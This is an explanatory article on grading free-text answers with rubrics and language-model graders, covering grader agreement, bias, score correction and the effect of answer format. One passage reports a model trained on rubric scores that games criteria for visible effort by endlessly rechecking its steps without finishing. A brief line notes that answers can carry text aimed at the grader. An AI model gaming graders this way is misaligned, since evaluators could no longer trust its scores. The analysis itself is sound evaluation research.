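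| Gives a result from 9% to 9.3% | yes | yes | no |
| Points | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The answer with the arithmetic slip scores far higher under the rubric than the one with the copied figure. Answer matching with the same range of results would do the reverse. If the examiner gives credit only for meeting every criterion, only the full explanation passes.

*ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that vague criteria can lead graders to interpret a rubric differently or to fall back on their overall impression. If the third criterion read "uses the false-alarm rate for healthy people", for example, a lenient grader could award the point to the copied figure because it mentions that rate.

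### What each design choice costs

Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews the choices behind such rubrics for law exams, in which students write out the solution to a case. The answers are many pages long, and different conclusions can be defensible. German courts can review the grades, so explicit rules govern what may count against a candidate.

Graders agree more when a criterion allows only yes or no, but the mark gives less information. A reply of "most positive results are false alarms" with no numbers shows some understanding of the false positives, yet it gets the same zero on the third criterion as a reply that leaves them out. Nagl points out that coarse labels raise agreement partly by discarding such differences. Splitting a criterion into smaller ones can recover some of the detail, but it doesn't always improve the marking.

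Graded criteria keep more detail, though their arithmetic can be misleading. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, a tool for revising texts, give each criterion k a weight w_k in percent and a level s_k from 1 to L:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ) / L

If four criteria have weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, and a text reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, its score is (25×3 + 20×2 + 30×3 + 25×3)/5 = 56 out of 100. A text at level 1, the lowest, on every criterion would still score 20.

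An examiner can weight the criteria by importance, but weights can defeat the purpose of the rubric. If the correct result in the medical item were worth four points instead of one, the answer with the copied figure and the answer with the arithmetic slip would both score 4 out of 8. Weights can also be negative. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, a reply gains 6 points for meeting one safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 for failing a formatting criterion, so a neat but dangerous answer can't score well. Because language models make mistakes when adding, Nagl recommends having a program calculate the total.

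Another choice is whether to give credit for reasoning or for results. A result is quick to check, but it gives little information about the steps. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, examined 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems by a small model, Qwen3-8B. Among the solutions with a correct final answer, half contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of all steps were wrong. Among the solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right.

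Marking the steps takes more work, and it can reward the appearance of reasoning. Xie and colleagues also studied a model trained to earn high rubric scores, which included points for visible effort such as self-correction. In 48.1% of its attempts at a competition test, the model kept rewriting and rechecking its steps, often without finishing. A criterion such as "checks the result" would be similarly easy to exploit in the medical item.

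A correct answer may also use a method that the examiner did not foresee. For example, someone could solve the medical item with odds. Before the test, the odds of illness are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one (90% against 9%), so the odds become 10 to 99, and the probability is 10/109, or 9.2%. This solution is correct and complete, but it doesn't involve counting the people who test positive, so a strict grader would give it 2 points out of 5, fewer than the answer with the arithmetic slip.

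German law forbids examiners from marking a conclusion as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently, although a weaker argument may earn fewer points. Nagl suggests writing separate criteria for each acceptable route and referring unforeseen routes to the examiner. It is difficult to make the routes worth the same. Suppose a law student must decide whether two people made a contract, for 4 points, and then how much compensation one owes the other for breaking it, for 6. A student who argues well that there was no contract never reaches the second question. This student can get at most 4 points if the answer is marked out of 10, but can get full marks for a much shorter answer if it is marked out of 4. No formula settles this, so the examiner has to set a rule or ask every student to discuss the compensation anyway.

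If the student is wrong that there was no contract, the missing second part is a follow-on error, meaning one caused only by an earlier mistake. Under German law, examiners may not penalise the same mistake twice. They may decide how much weight to give the original mistake, and any new mistake counts separately. The arithmetic slip in the medical item is a simple case. Dividing 9 by 90 is the right step given the reply's own figure of 81, so the reply meets the fourth criterion and loses only the point for the result. If the rubric had another criterion for finding "about 89" false positives, the same slip would lose the reply two points. To avoid double penalties, the grader must check later steps against the reply's own figures, which is slower than comparing them with a worked solution. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested on follow-on errors or alternative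 routes.

Some errors should fail an answer whatever its other merits. A reply that calculates 9.2% correctly but then tells the patient that they almost certainly have the disease would still get all five points. The examiner can add a rule that such advice fails the reply, but has to do so before marking begins, because examiners disagree about which errors are this serious. The rule also makes a grader's mistakes matter more, since a reply loses its whole score if the grader wrongly finds such an error in it.

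### Do question-specific criteria improve agreement?

Language models can be almost useless at grading law exams when they have neither a sample solution nor a rubric. In one experiment that Nagl reviews, open models graded German criminal-law papers this way, and their grades barely correlated with the human grades. Another study, *GradeLegal*, measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Without a sample solution or a rubric, agreement was 0.31 in criminal law and 0.58 in public law. With both, it was 0.60 and 0.91. For GPT-5, the rubric helped more than the sample solution did.

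However, the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, and the study used only 87 student papers. Evidence from the United States is more consistent. Kevin Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 papers from four law-school exams. The correlation between its grades and the professors' was 0.66 to 0.80 with a simple prompt, and 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. Asking the model to score each part of the rubric separately did not improve the results further.

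General criteria can also work if the grader has a reference solution. On BenGER, a set of German legal cases that Nagl helped to create, scores from a grader with ten general criteria and a reference solution correlated at 0.76 with the average scores of three human reviewers. Information about the particular question seems to help, whether it comes as a rubric or as a solution.

Breaking a general standard into a checklist is less reliable. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of grading argumentative essays. The table shows how closely each method agreed with human grades, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

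| Grader | One overall grade | Checklist | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The checklist clearly helped only the weakest model, and it made the largest Llama model worse. On a test of summaries, it helped three of the four models. RULERS, the researchers' own method, also uses a checklist, but it requires quotations from the essay as evidence and adjusts its scores to match human grades on 200 essays. The other methods in the table did not have those grades, though Hong and colleagues report that the adjustment alone does not explain the improvement. But Nagl argues that fitting a rubric's weights to human grades changes the standard itself, so the examiner should have to approve the result.

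### Near-full marks for failed exam papers

The Polish National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must write a judgment on a fictional case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the exam. The official committee graded the models' judgments. GPT-4o also graded them, using the correct legal analysis and eight criteria from the committee's documents. To pass, a candidate needs 50 points out of 100 and must make no fundamental errors.

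| Judgment written by | Total from committee | Total from GPT-4o | Use of the law, committee (of 30) | Use of the law, GPT-4o (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three papers. The judgments cited provisions that did not exist or did not apply, and Bielik, a small Polish model, dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding. GPT-4o missed most of these errors. It also scored the worst paper only 5 points below the best, while the committee put them 29 points apart. The two came much closer on language, where GPT-4o gave each paper 8 out of 10 and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3. At first, the texts seemed legally sound even to the committee's members.

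GPT-4o's criteria were general, so the case does not show that question-specific rubrics fail. The criterion on the use of the law required the judgment to rely on existing, necessary and applicable laws, but did not name them. GPT-4o had to find for itself how the judgment differed from the correct analysis and turn those differences into a score between 0 and 30. A list of yes-or-no criteria, each naming a provision and the fact it applies to, would have left it less room to mark generously. Nobody has tested whether such a list, or a rule about fundamental errors, would have caught these failures. GPT-4o is also an old model, and it graded only three papers.

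### A large medical benchmark

OpenAI's HealthBench was an early large benchmark that used criteria physicians wrote for individual questions. It no longer separates current models well. When *InclusionMed* (2026) ran it on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the standard deviation of their scores was at most 4 points out of 100.

*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder successor to HealthBench, with 525 cases in which physicians ask for help with patient care, paperwork or medical research. The developers started with 15,079 candidates and favoured those that OpenAI's recent models did poorly on. In about a third of the cases, the physicians were trying to make the model fail. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each case in three rounds.

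Each criterion carries points, and GPT-5.4 decides whether a reply meets it. Long replies have more chances to meet criteria, so the score includes a correction for length. If s is the uncorrected score, on a scale where 1 is full marks, and ℓ is the length of the reply in characters, then

corrected score = s − 0.0000294 × (ℓ − 2,000)

Every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 lowers a reply's score by about 2.9 points out of 100. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), replies from the medical model KMed-31B averaged about 4,400 characters, so it lost 7 points and scored 43.1 after the deduction. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3,100 characters, lost 3 points and scored 59.1. The correction is crude because it penalizes useful detail as much as padding.

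Evidence about the grader comes mainly from the original HealthBench. Nagl reports that on 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well GPT-5.4 grades the new criteria.

The developers also had specialists answer every case, with web access and no time limit. A version of ChatGPT for clinicians that runs on GPT-5.4 scored higher than the specialists and all other models. GPT-5.4 was therefore grading its own replies, which may have helped it, although choosing cases that OpenAI's models found hard put it at a disadvantage. The specialists may also have lost points by being brief, since a physician who leaves out what a colleague already knows will miss any criterion that requires it. In *WHBench*, medical experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically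 wrote 200 to 500.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, is stricter about partial coverage. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 yes-or-no criteria, and a reply that meets too few of them gets no credit. The benchmark also uses two model graders, one of them trained on physicians' judgments.

### Who should write the criteria

Rubric-based benchmarks take a lot of expert work. The original HealthBench needed 262 physicians, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics. For PLawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark that Nagl reviews, each question and its rubric took about three hours of expert time.

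Language models can write criteria far more cheaply than experts, but the criteria are worse. The survey reports that replacing model-written criteria with expert ones made model graders about 27% more accurate on RubricBench, a test of rubrics. In another experiment, scores were too high when the same model wrote the rubric and did the grading. On the medical item, for example, a model that confuses the two probabilities might write "gives a result of 90%" as a criterion and then give its own answer the point.

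In the comparisons that Nagl found, the models wrote their rubrics without seeing a reference solution. A solution should help, but it doesn't specify how many points each step deserves, which other methods are acceptable or which errors are serious. Nagl would let a model draft the rubric if it identifies the source of each criterion and the examiner reviews the draft. No one yet knows whether a rubric produced this way can match one written by an expert at an acceptable cost.

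Xie and colleagues tried to base model-written criteria on real mistakes. They had GPT-5 solve each mathematics problem several times, sorted the attempts by whether the final answer was right, and asked GPT-5 to write criteria that separated the two groups. They produced rubrics for about 16,000 problems. For the medical item, the method would probably produce a criterion that penalizes giving the detection rate as the answer. But if the reference answer were 9%, a reply that copied the false-alarm rate would be grouped with the correct attempts, and comparing the two groups would not expose the mistake.

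### Comparing answers in pairs

A grader can choose the better of two answers without using any criteria, and many such choices together produce a ranking. People often find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to say how good either one is, and experts may recognise qualities, such as persuasiveness, that they would struggle to list in advance.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison on 30 legal tasks in *JudgmentBench*. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality, which differed in depth, precision, nuance and other features. 51 lawyers scored some answers with rubrics that legal experts had written for each task, and compared others in pairs. Rankings from the pairwise choices had an average Spearman correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for rankings from the rubric scores. Comparisons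 were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

The two methods differed much less in individual judgments than in these correlations. A single comparison favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time, and two rubric scores from the same lawyer did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Combining judgments magnifies this difference. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task, and if their judgments are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time when each lawyer is right 67% of the time, but only about 64% of the time when each is right 54% of the time.

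The better answers were also longer. When the researchers reversed which answer was longer and asked again, they estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. With only the remaining third, a single comparison would be right about 56% of the time, hardly more often than the rubric scores. This figure may understate the value of the comparisons, because a thorough legal answer often has to be long, and length may have influenced the rubric scores too.

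The rubrics may have measured something other than how well an answer was written and argued, which is what the researchers had varied. On about three quarters of the criteria, answers from different levels got the same points. Real answers often also differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric can record that. Model graders were also better at comparing answers than at scoring them, but their rankings were not close to the lawyers' with either method. For GPT-5.4, the correlation was 0.375 with comparisons and 0.200 with rubrics.

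Ranking answers doesn't show whether any of them is good enough. For the medical item, comparing in pairs would probably put the full explanation first, the arithmetic slip second and the copied figure last, as the rubric does. But if the only replies were 90% and 81%, one of them would still rank first. The choice alone also doesn't show a student what was missing, and an answer's place can change when new answers are added. Nagl therefore considers pairwise comparison better suited to ranking models than to grading exams. A grader can also consult a rubric while comparing answers, but on the four American law exams this worked no better than scoring each paper directly with the rubric.

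## How often graders agree and where they err

People who grade free text often disagree, so human marks are an imperfect standard for judging a model grader. In a 1968 study that Nagl reviews, 17 professors at American law schools each marked the same set of essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, meaning that about 58% of the variation in them came from agreed-upon differences between the essays. The average of all 17 grades had a reliability of 0.96.

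The second figure follows from the first. If r is the reliability of one grader and the graders' errors are independent, the average of k graders has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the professors, this is 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) ≈ 0.96. Two professors would reach 0.73. But averaging only removes errors that differ between graders. If all 17 professors gave extra marks for long essays, the average would still include those extra marks.

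In another study that Nagl reviews, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts from a German mock exam in law, using a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On the 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. Those are the extremes of a large group, so two of these graders would typically differ by less, about 2 points if the grades roughly follow a bell curve. A point scheme can narrow the spread between the highest and lowest grades, which in a separate German experiment was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one.

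Graders sometimes disagree about the standard rather than the answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer from the Thai bar exam that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. It reached an acceptable conclusion but did not cite the provision that decided the case. The first examiner considered this a fatal gap, and the other two evidently did not. Three language models scored it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The models agreed far more closely than the examiners did, but no examiner had given a mark in that range.

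Graders also disagree about questions with definite answers. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), three analysts with finance degrees marked each of 1,200 model replies to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. They had a correct solution for reference and could choose "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". All three gave the same mark in only 54% of cases. A single mistake anywhere in a reply made the whole reply incorrect, and an analyst could easily overlook one.

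### Comparing a model grader with people

A model grader's agreement with a person should be judged against how well people agree with each other. A chance-corrected agreement of 0.60 would be poor if people agreed at 0.95, but good if they agreed at 0.59. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and several models checked replies to 101 tasks against the same rubrics. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.589 between the two experts. The average kappa with the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are comparable because each measures agreement with one expert at a time.

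Many studies instead compare the model with the average of several people, and people only with each other. This favours the model because an average contains less random error than a single person's grades. The law professors show how large the effect can be. A typical professor's grades correlate at 0.58 with a colleague's. The average of 16 colleagues has a reliability of 0.957, so the same professor's grades would correlate with that average at

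√(0.58 × 0.957) ≈ 0.75

The professor's grading is no better in the second comparison. A model that correlated at 0.70 with the average would be worse than a typical professor measured the same way, even though 0.70 is higher than the professors' 0.58.

The 0.76 reported in the previous section for the grader of German legal cases is a correlation of this kind, with the average of three reviewers. A single reviewer had a reliability of 0.63. By the same arithmetic, the model's correlation with one reviewer would be about 0.66, so most of its apparent lead over a single reviewer disappears. A majority vote has the same effect as an average. In a legal research benchmark that Nagl reviews, model graders agreed with the majority of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with each other at 0.64.

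One solution is the alternative annotator test, which leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining people about as well as the omitted person does. Even a fair comparison can make the grader look better than it is if the researchers drop the difficult answers. Krumdick and colleagues removed the 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no consensus or agreed that they were unsure, so their results apply to the clearer cases.

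### Similar correlations, very different grades

If a model gives every exam exactly three points too many, its grades still correlate perfectly with the correct ones. The error does not change how the exams rank, but it can pass students who should have failed.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured such differences in strictness. Twelve models graded 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model's grades correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest model graded 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. The table shows four of the twelve models.

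| Grader | Correlation with human scores | Average difference from human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 |

Someone who chose a grader by correlation alone would pick Claude Opus 4.6, which gave one of the lowest average grades. The human scores may be too generous, since they come from online practice platforms with only one score per essay. If so, the difference between each model's grades and the human scores would shift by the same amount, and the 219-point gap between the models would not change.

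Trained people differ much less in strictness than models do. Sunkavalli also used four sets of American school essays, each marked by two trained graders. Within each set, the two graders' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while those of the strictest and most lenient of 11 models differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, the models' strictness still varied about 8 to 15 times as much.

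With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays got a pass from human graders but a fail from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to estimate the model's average error and subtracted it from the other grades. The share of wrongly failed essays fell to 10%, but 16% of all essays now wrongly passed. A constant correction cannot remove disagreements about individual essays. It also works badly if the error depends on an essay's quality. In two of the four American sets, the models became stricter as the essays got better, so a single correction would be too large for weak essays and too small for strong ones.

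### Models can agree and still be wrong

Models grading the same answers may disagree because the rubric is unclear. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, October 2026) tested whether clarifying the rubric would help. Five models applied rubrics for news summaries, medical conversations and everyday dialogues. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria on which they disagreed most, without seeing any human marks.

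On the summaries, agreement among the models rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for any number of graders. Rewriting the same number of other criteria barely changed this agreement. The models' agreement with the experts did not improve. Kendall's tau between the models' average scores and the experts' was 0.501 before the change and 0.494 after, a difference well within the margin of error. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed reliably.

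Han and Kim explain that a disagreement between models shows where a criterion is ambiguous, but not which reading the experts intended. For example, if graders disagreed on whether the copied figure in the medical item meets a vague criterion, an editor could rewrite the criterion to award the point for any mention of the 9%, and the graders would then all agree on the wrong grade.

In a preliminary check, Han and Kim found a different kind of shared error. One criterion required that a reply not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply consisting only of questions failed this criterion, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong mark without an explanation.

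Shared errors limit what a panel of graders can achieve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 medical criteria that a specialised grading model had marked wrongly. Three language models repeated its mistakes in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Across the tests in that comparison, the three models' majority or median mark was never more accurate than the best single grader, although the researchers gave that grader an advantage by choosing it from the same data. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites the opposite result, where a panel of small models from different families tracked human marks better than one large model. A panel can help when its members make different mistakes, but Feng and colleagues point out that averaging cannot remove a mistake they all make.

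### Errors in one direction

Grading errors that consistently favour certain answers do not cancel out over a large test, as occasional slips tend to. Researchers have paid particular attention to four such errors.

Graders tend to reward length. The effect is hard to measure because a longer answer may also contain more of what the question asks for, but the deduction for length in HealthBench Professional, about 2.9 points out of 100 per 1,000 characters, gives a rough idea of its size. Comparing a model grader with human graders may not reveal the problem, since law examiners also give higher grades to longer answers, and length seems to have swayed the 51 lawyers who compared answers in pairs. A more direct test is to pad an answer without adding anything relevant and see whether its mark rises.

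A model may also favour text that it or a related model wrote. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes research that attributes this preference partly to how familiar the text is to the grader, whichever model wrote it. Krumdick and colleagues found that models marked more wrong answers as correct when grading their own replies than when grading others', especially without a human-written reference answer. But models do not always mark their own work too high. In *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture (how processors and memory are designed), two models graded their own answers and human experts checked them. The table gives the results for 100 answers from each model.

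| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Right according to the experts | 55 | 72 |
| Right according to the model | 51 | 78 |
| Wrong answers the model passed | 3 of 45 | 8 of 28 |
| Right answers the model failed | 7 of 55 | 2 of 72 |

Each model agreed with the experts on 90 of its 100 answers, so the agreement rate does not show that Claude was too strict and Gemini too lenient. The models did not grade each other here, so Gemini may be lenient with other models' answers too.

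The third error is much larger: graders often cannot tell right answers from wrong ones on questions they cannot answer themselves. Krumdick and colleagues had each model answer the questions and also grade other replies to them. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each model's grades and the human marks.

| Grader | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it got wrong | Questions it got wrong, with a human-written reference answer |
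|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

GPT-4o's kappa across all questions was 0.48, but it graded badly on the questions it had itself answered wrong. Giving the grader a reference answer solved most of this problem. With one, even the small Qwen model had a higher overall kappa (0.63) than GPT-4o had without one.

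However, the reference has to be right, so relying on one written by a model can be risky. When GPT-4o compared two replies to a question it had got wrong, its kappa was 0.80 when given a human-written reference answer and 0.14 when given its own. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 references GPT-4 wrote for the mathematics and reasoning questions in an older benchmark, MT-Bench, were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

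These graders are old, and current models can answer far more questions. But developers now choose harder questions too, often because the best models fail them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) also confirms the value of a reference answer. In one of its tests, a grader's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) was 0.919 with a reference answer and 0.645 with neither a reference answer nor any other source of the relevant facts. Part of the gain was automatic, because the right answers in this test repeated the reference. For summaries, where many texts are acceptable, a reference answer did not help and may have led the grader to object to correct sentences.

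Finally, a grader can give the same answer different marks on different runs. Han and Kim had their five models grade some summaries three times on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-6 Luna's scores differed between two runs in 24.6% of comparisons, and Claude Haiku 4.5's differed in 2.2%. On yes-or-no medical criteria, the rates were 8.6% and zero. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the ratings of twelve graders also varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale.

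Repeating the grading and averaging the marks makes them more stable but no more accurate. Sunkavalli found that most models needed only one run to give reproducible scores, but those scores could still be more than 100 points below the human ones. Switching to a newer version of a model can change the marks more than running the same version again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite graded them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If a school changed versions between two years, that change alone could make its students' writing appear to have improved or declined sharply.

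An answer can also contain text that is meant to influence the grader.

### What grading errors do to a score

When each answer simply passes or fails, two error rates determine how far a score is off. Let p be a model's true accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and g the share of right answers that it fails. Right answers make up a share p of the total, and 1 − g of them pass. Wrong answers make up 1 − p, and f of them pass. The reported accuracy is therefore

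reported accuracy = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f

If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers (f = 0.10) and rejects 5% of correct ones (g = 0.05), a model with a true accuracy of 0.70 scores 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.695. A model with a true accuracy of 0.60 scores 0.61. The grader's errors slightly lower the better model's score and raise the other's, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8.5.

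Rearranging the formula shows why:

reported accuracy = f + p(1 − f − g)

Grading errors multiply any difference in p between two models by 1 − f − g, here 0.85. The better model still scores higher as long as the error rates are the same for both models and add up to less than 1. If they add up to 1, the marks carry no information about whether answers are right. The errors cancel out at p = f/(f + g), which is about 0.67 in this example. Reported scores are too high below that point and too low above it.

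*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, compares a model grader's judgments with people's. People judged 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers correct, but the grader passed only 62.1%. It failed 15% of the right answers, some because they were less specific than the official answer, and passed 3.2% of the wrong ones. Although the grader agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, the reported score was almost 10 points too low.

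False passes distort the score more on a very hard test. Suppose a model answers 2% of the questions correctly and the grader misjudges 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The reported accuracy is then 6.8%, more than three times the true figure, and 72% of the answers that pass are wrong. The same happens in the medical item, where counting positive results would give a disease rate of 9.8% instead of 1%.

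### Correcting the score

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. It solves the formula for the true accuracy:

p = (reported accuracy − f) / (1 − f − g)

For the disease, this gives (0.0981 − 0.09)/0.81 = 0.01, the true rate. The divisor, 0.81, is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Subtracting those rates gives a wrong answer to the original question, but it is a necessary step in the correction.

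To estimate f and g, people have to mark a sample of the answers that the model has graded. The uncertainty of these estimates carries over to the corrected score. If the sample contains m₁ right and m₀ wrong answers and the test itself is very large, the standard error of the corrected accuracy is approximately

√[p² × g(1 − g)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀] / (1 − f − g)

With 100 answers of each kind and a true accuracy of 0.70, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 4 points either side. A sample this size could not reliably separate two models that are 2 points apart, however many questions the models answered. In this example, marking extra right answers would narrow the interval more than marking extra wrong ones, because most of the uncertainty comes from g. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a small sample and using it to decide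 how to divide the rest of the human marking.

The sample and the test can have different proportions of right answers, but f and g must be the same in both. They may differ if the sample comes from a different model, because one model may write more convincing wrong answers than another.

Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 0.70 and the grader has the same error rates as before, so A scores 0.695. Model B has a true accuracy of 0.66, but the grader passes 25% of its wrong answers instead of 10%. B then scores 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.25 = 0.712, which is higher than A's score. Differing error rates can also exaggerate a real lead. In *QuArch*, Gemini led Claude by 17 points when experts graded the answers and by 27 points when each model graded its own.

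Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that 1 − f − g on MMLU-Pro varied widely with the model being graded. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, it was 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 0.09, hardly better than chance, for Gemma 3 12B's. Gemma 4 31B, a stronger grader, did better on both (0.53 and 0.18), but the difference remained. In mathematics, its figures were much closer, at 0.67 and 0.64.

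Correcting both models with error rates measured on only one of them can then make a comparison less accurate, because the formula divides any mismatch by 1 − f − g, which enlarges it. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the better model came out behind after correction, with a confidence interval that appeared to rule out a lead. Even without a correction, the order can be wrong when models are close. When Mistral Large graded two models that were 0.3 points apart in mathematics, they came out 4.6 points apart in the opposite order.

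### Checks to report

A reader can judge a score from a model grader only with some information about the grader. A study should report:

- The grader's exact version, settings and instructions, and whether any of them changed during the study. Sunkavalli recommends regrading a fixed set of answers at regular intervals. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, while the smallest change needed about 100.
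- How people marked the comparison sample. They should work independently, because second graders tend to move towards a grade they have already seen. The study should also say how it treated answers they disagreed on.
- The model's agreement with individual people, next to their agreement with each other on the same answers and by the same measure.
- The shares of wrong answers passed and right answers failed, separately for every tested model and with confidence intervals. If a study applies one correction to several models, it should first show that their error rates are similar. The raw score should appear alongside the corrected one.
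- For marks on a scale, the average difference from human marks as well as the correlation, ideally for weak and strong answers separately.
- How much the marks vary when the same grader marks the same answers again.
- The marks for control answers whose quality is known in advance. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, uses three for each case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. Nagl also suggests altered versions of real answers, such as a padded one that should gain nothing and one without a decisive reason that should lose points. For the medical item, the examiner could submit the full explanation, the copied figure, and a copied figure surrounded by several correct but irrelevant sentences about medical tests.

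## How the format changes scores and the order of models

Most models score lower when they have to answer without options, even when the marking is reliable. The size of the drop is weak evidence of which model is better. Studies that compare the formats can support three separate claims: scores fall without options, the score gaps between models grow or shrink, and some models change rank. The first claim has the most evidence, but the third matters most to someone choosing between models.

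### When two models change places

If a model's multiple-choice accuracy is M and its format gap is G, its free-text accuracy is M − G. In free text, model A therefore leads model B by

(M_A − M_B) − (G_A − G_B)

Suppose model A scores higher than model B on multiple choice. B scores higher on free text only if A's format gap (its multiple-choice score minus its free-text score) exceeds B's by more than A's multiple-choice lead. For example, if A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.80 on multiple choice, with gaps of 0.12 and 0.05, their free-text scores are 0.70 and 0.75. B overtakes A because the gaps differ by 0.07, which is more than A's lead of 0.02. If the gaps were equal, even if they were large, A would stay ahead by 0.02.

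Removing the options lowers some models' scores more than others' because some models rely on the options for more of their correct answers. On the medical item, a model that picks 9% because it is the only low figure loses the mark without the options, while one that calculates 9.2% keeps it. Two models with the same multiple-choice score can differ a lot in how often they use the options this way.

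Blind guessing also raises multiple-choice scores above free-text scores, but on average it can't change the order of the models. Guessing among k options shrinks every lead to (k − 1)/k of its free-text size, because the weaker model guesses on more questions. With four options, a 12-point lead in free text becomes 9 points in multiple choice.

### Twelve models on medical exam questions

*From Small to Large* (November 2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical exam questions, with four answer options and again without them. Claude Sonnet 5 marked the free-text answers against the answer key. An expert checked 50 of these marks, agreed with 49 and called one borderline. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them, and every model lost between 24 and 40 percentage points.

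Some of that fall comes from questions that depend on their options, rather than from missing knowledge. The researchers kept every question when they removed the options, including one that asks for "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth. No model could know which true statement the examiner had in mind. Another question, which asks which of the following is a tool used in gene editing, has several correct answers, but the key gives only CRISPR.

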